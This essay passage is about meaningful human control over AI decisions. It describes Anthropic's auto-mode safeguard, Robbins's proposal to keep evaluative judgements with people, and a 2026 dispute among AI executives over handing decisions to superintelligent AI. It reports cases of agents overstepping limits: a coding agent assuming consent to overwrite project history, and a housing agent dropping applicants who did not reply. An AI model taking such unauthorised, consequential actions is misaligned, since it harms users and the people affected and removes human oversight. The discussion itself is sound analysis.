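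In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. A request to tidy up a code change, for example, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Deciding what someone has consented to is close to the judgement that human review is supposed to supply. Auto mode returns control to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, but the user must then make sense of a situation they were not following. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

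Robbins (2020), in *Meaningful human control over opaque machines*, would instead restrict which decisions machines make. A machine would be allowed to describe a man as alone and loitering, but only a person could call him suspicious, because that word implies that something is wrong with his behaviour. People can verify a description. Robbins argues that if an opaque machine makes the evaluation, people lose control over which facts count as reasons for it.

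This resembles the fact-checking experiment in which people did better when given evidence without a verdict. However, descriptions can be wrong, as the military's description of the school in Minab was. They can also contain a judgement that is easy to overlook. For example, describing a babysitter's late arrival as "lack of supervision" sounds factual but blames the parent.

Robbins's rule is harder to apply to agents, because an action can express an evaluation without any evaluative words. By removing the woman from the list, the housing agent treats her silence as evidence that she doesn't need a home. Under the rule, the agent could list the people who had not replied, but an employee would decide whether to remove them. At five minutes each, 140 decisions would take nearly 12 hours. That seems reasonable when a mistake could deprive someone of a home, but an office that bought the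 agent to save staff time may not want to spend those hours.

### The dispute over handing decisions to more capable systems

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should keep making such decisions once AI is better at making them. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported a common view inside Anthropic that people should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. On this view, if AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing it control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive far less once statistics show the cars are safer.

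Mills cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Amodei has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Mills (2026) summarises his reply in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Amodei opposes handing over governance, but he considers automating particular tasks clearly desirable in many cases because it will save lives. He would accept limits on AI that builds more powerful AI and on deployments that put people out of work too quickly. Axios stood by its original report.

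Executives at other companies put more emphasis on keeping people in control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had argued in October that the industry shares a "silent consensus" that machines will displace people as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes Ball explaining that people hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

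Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products, and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). A few days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want AI companies to agree on those limits and to require safeguards before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

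Amodei and Altman disagree less than the argument suggests, since Amodei also called handing over governance "a terrible idea." It is harder to say where a task ends and governance begins. Screening a report of child abuse is a task for the agency's staff, but it is also a decision by the state about whether to enter someone's home. The comparison with self-driving cars is also limited, because people can count crashes but have no such record for decisions about surgery on premature babies.

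OpenAI's proposed limits address the worry that people will no longer understand the systems they are supposed to control. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 20 years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore". Limits on capability might reduce that danger, but people could still give approval without reading what they are approving.
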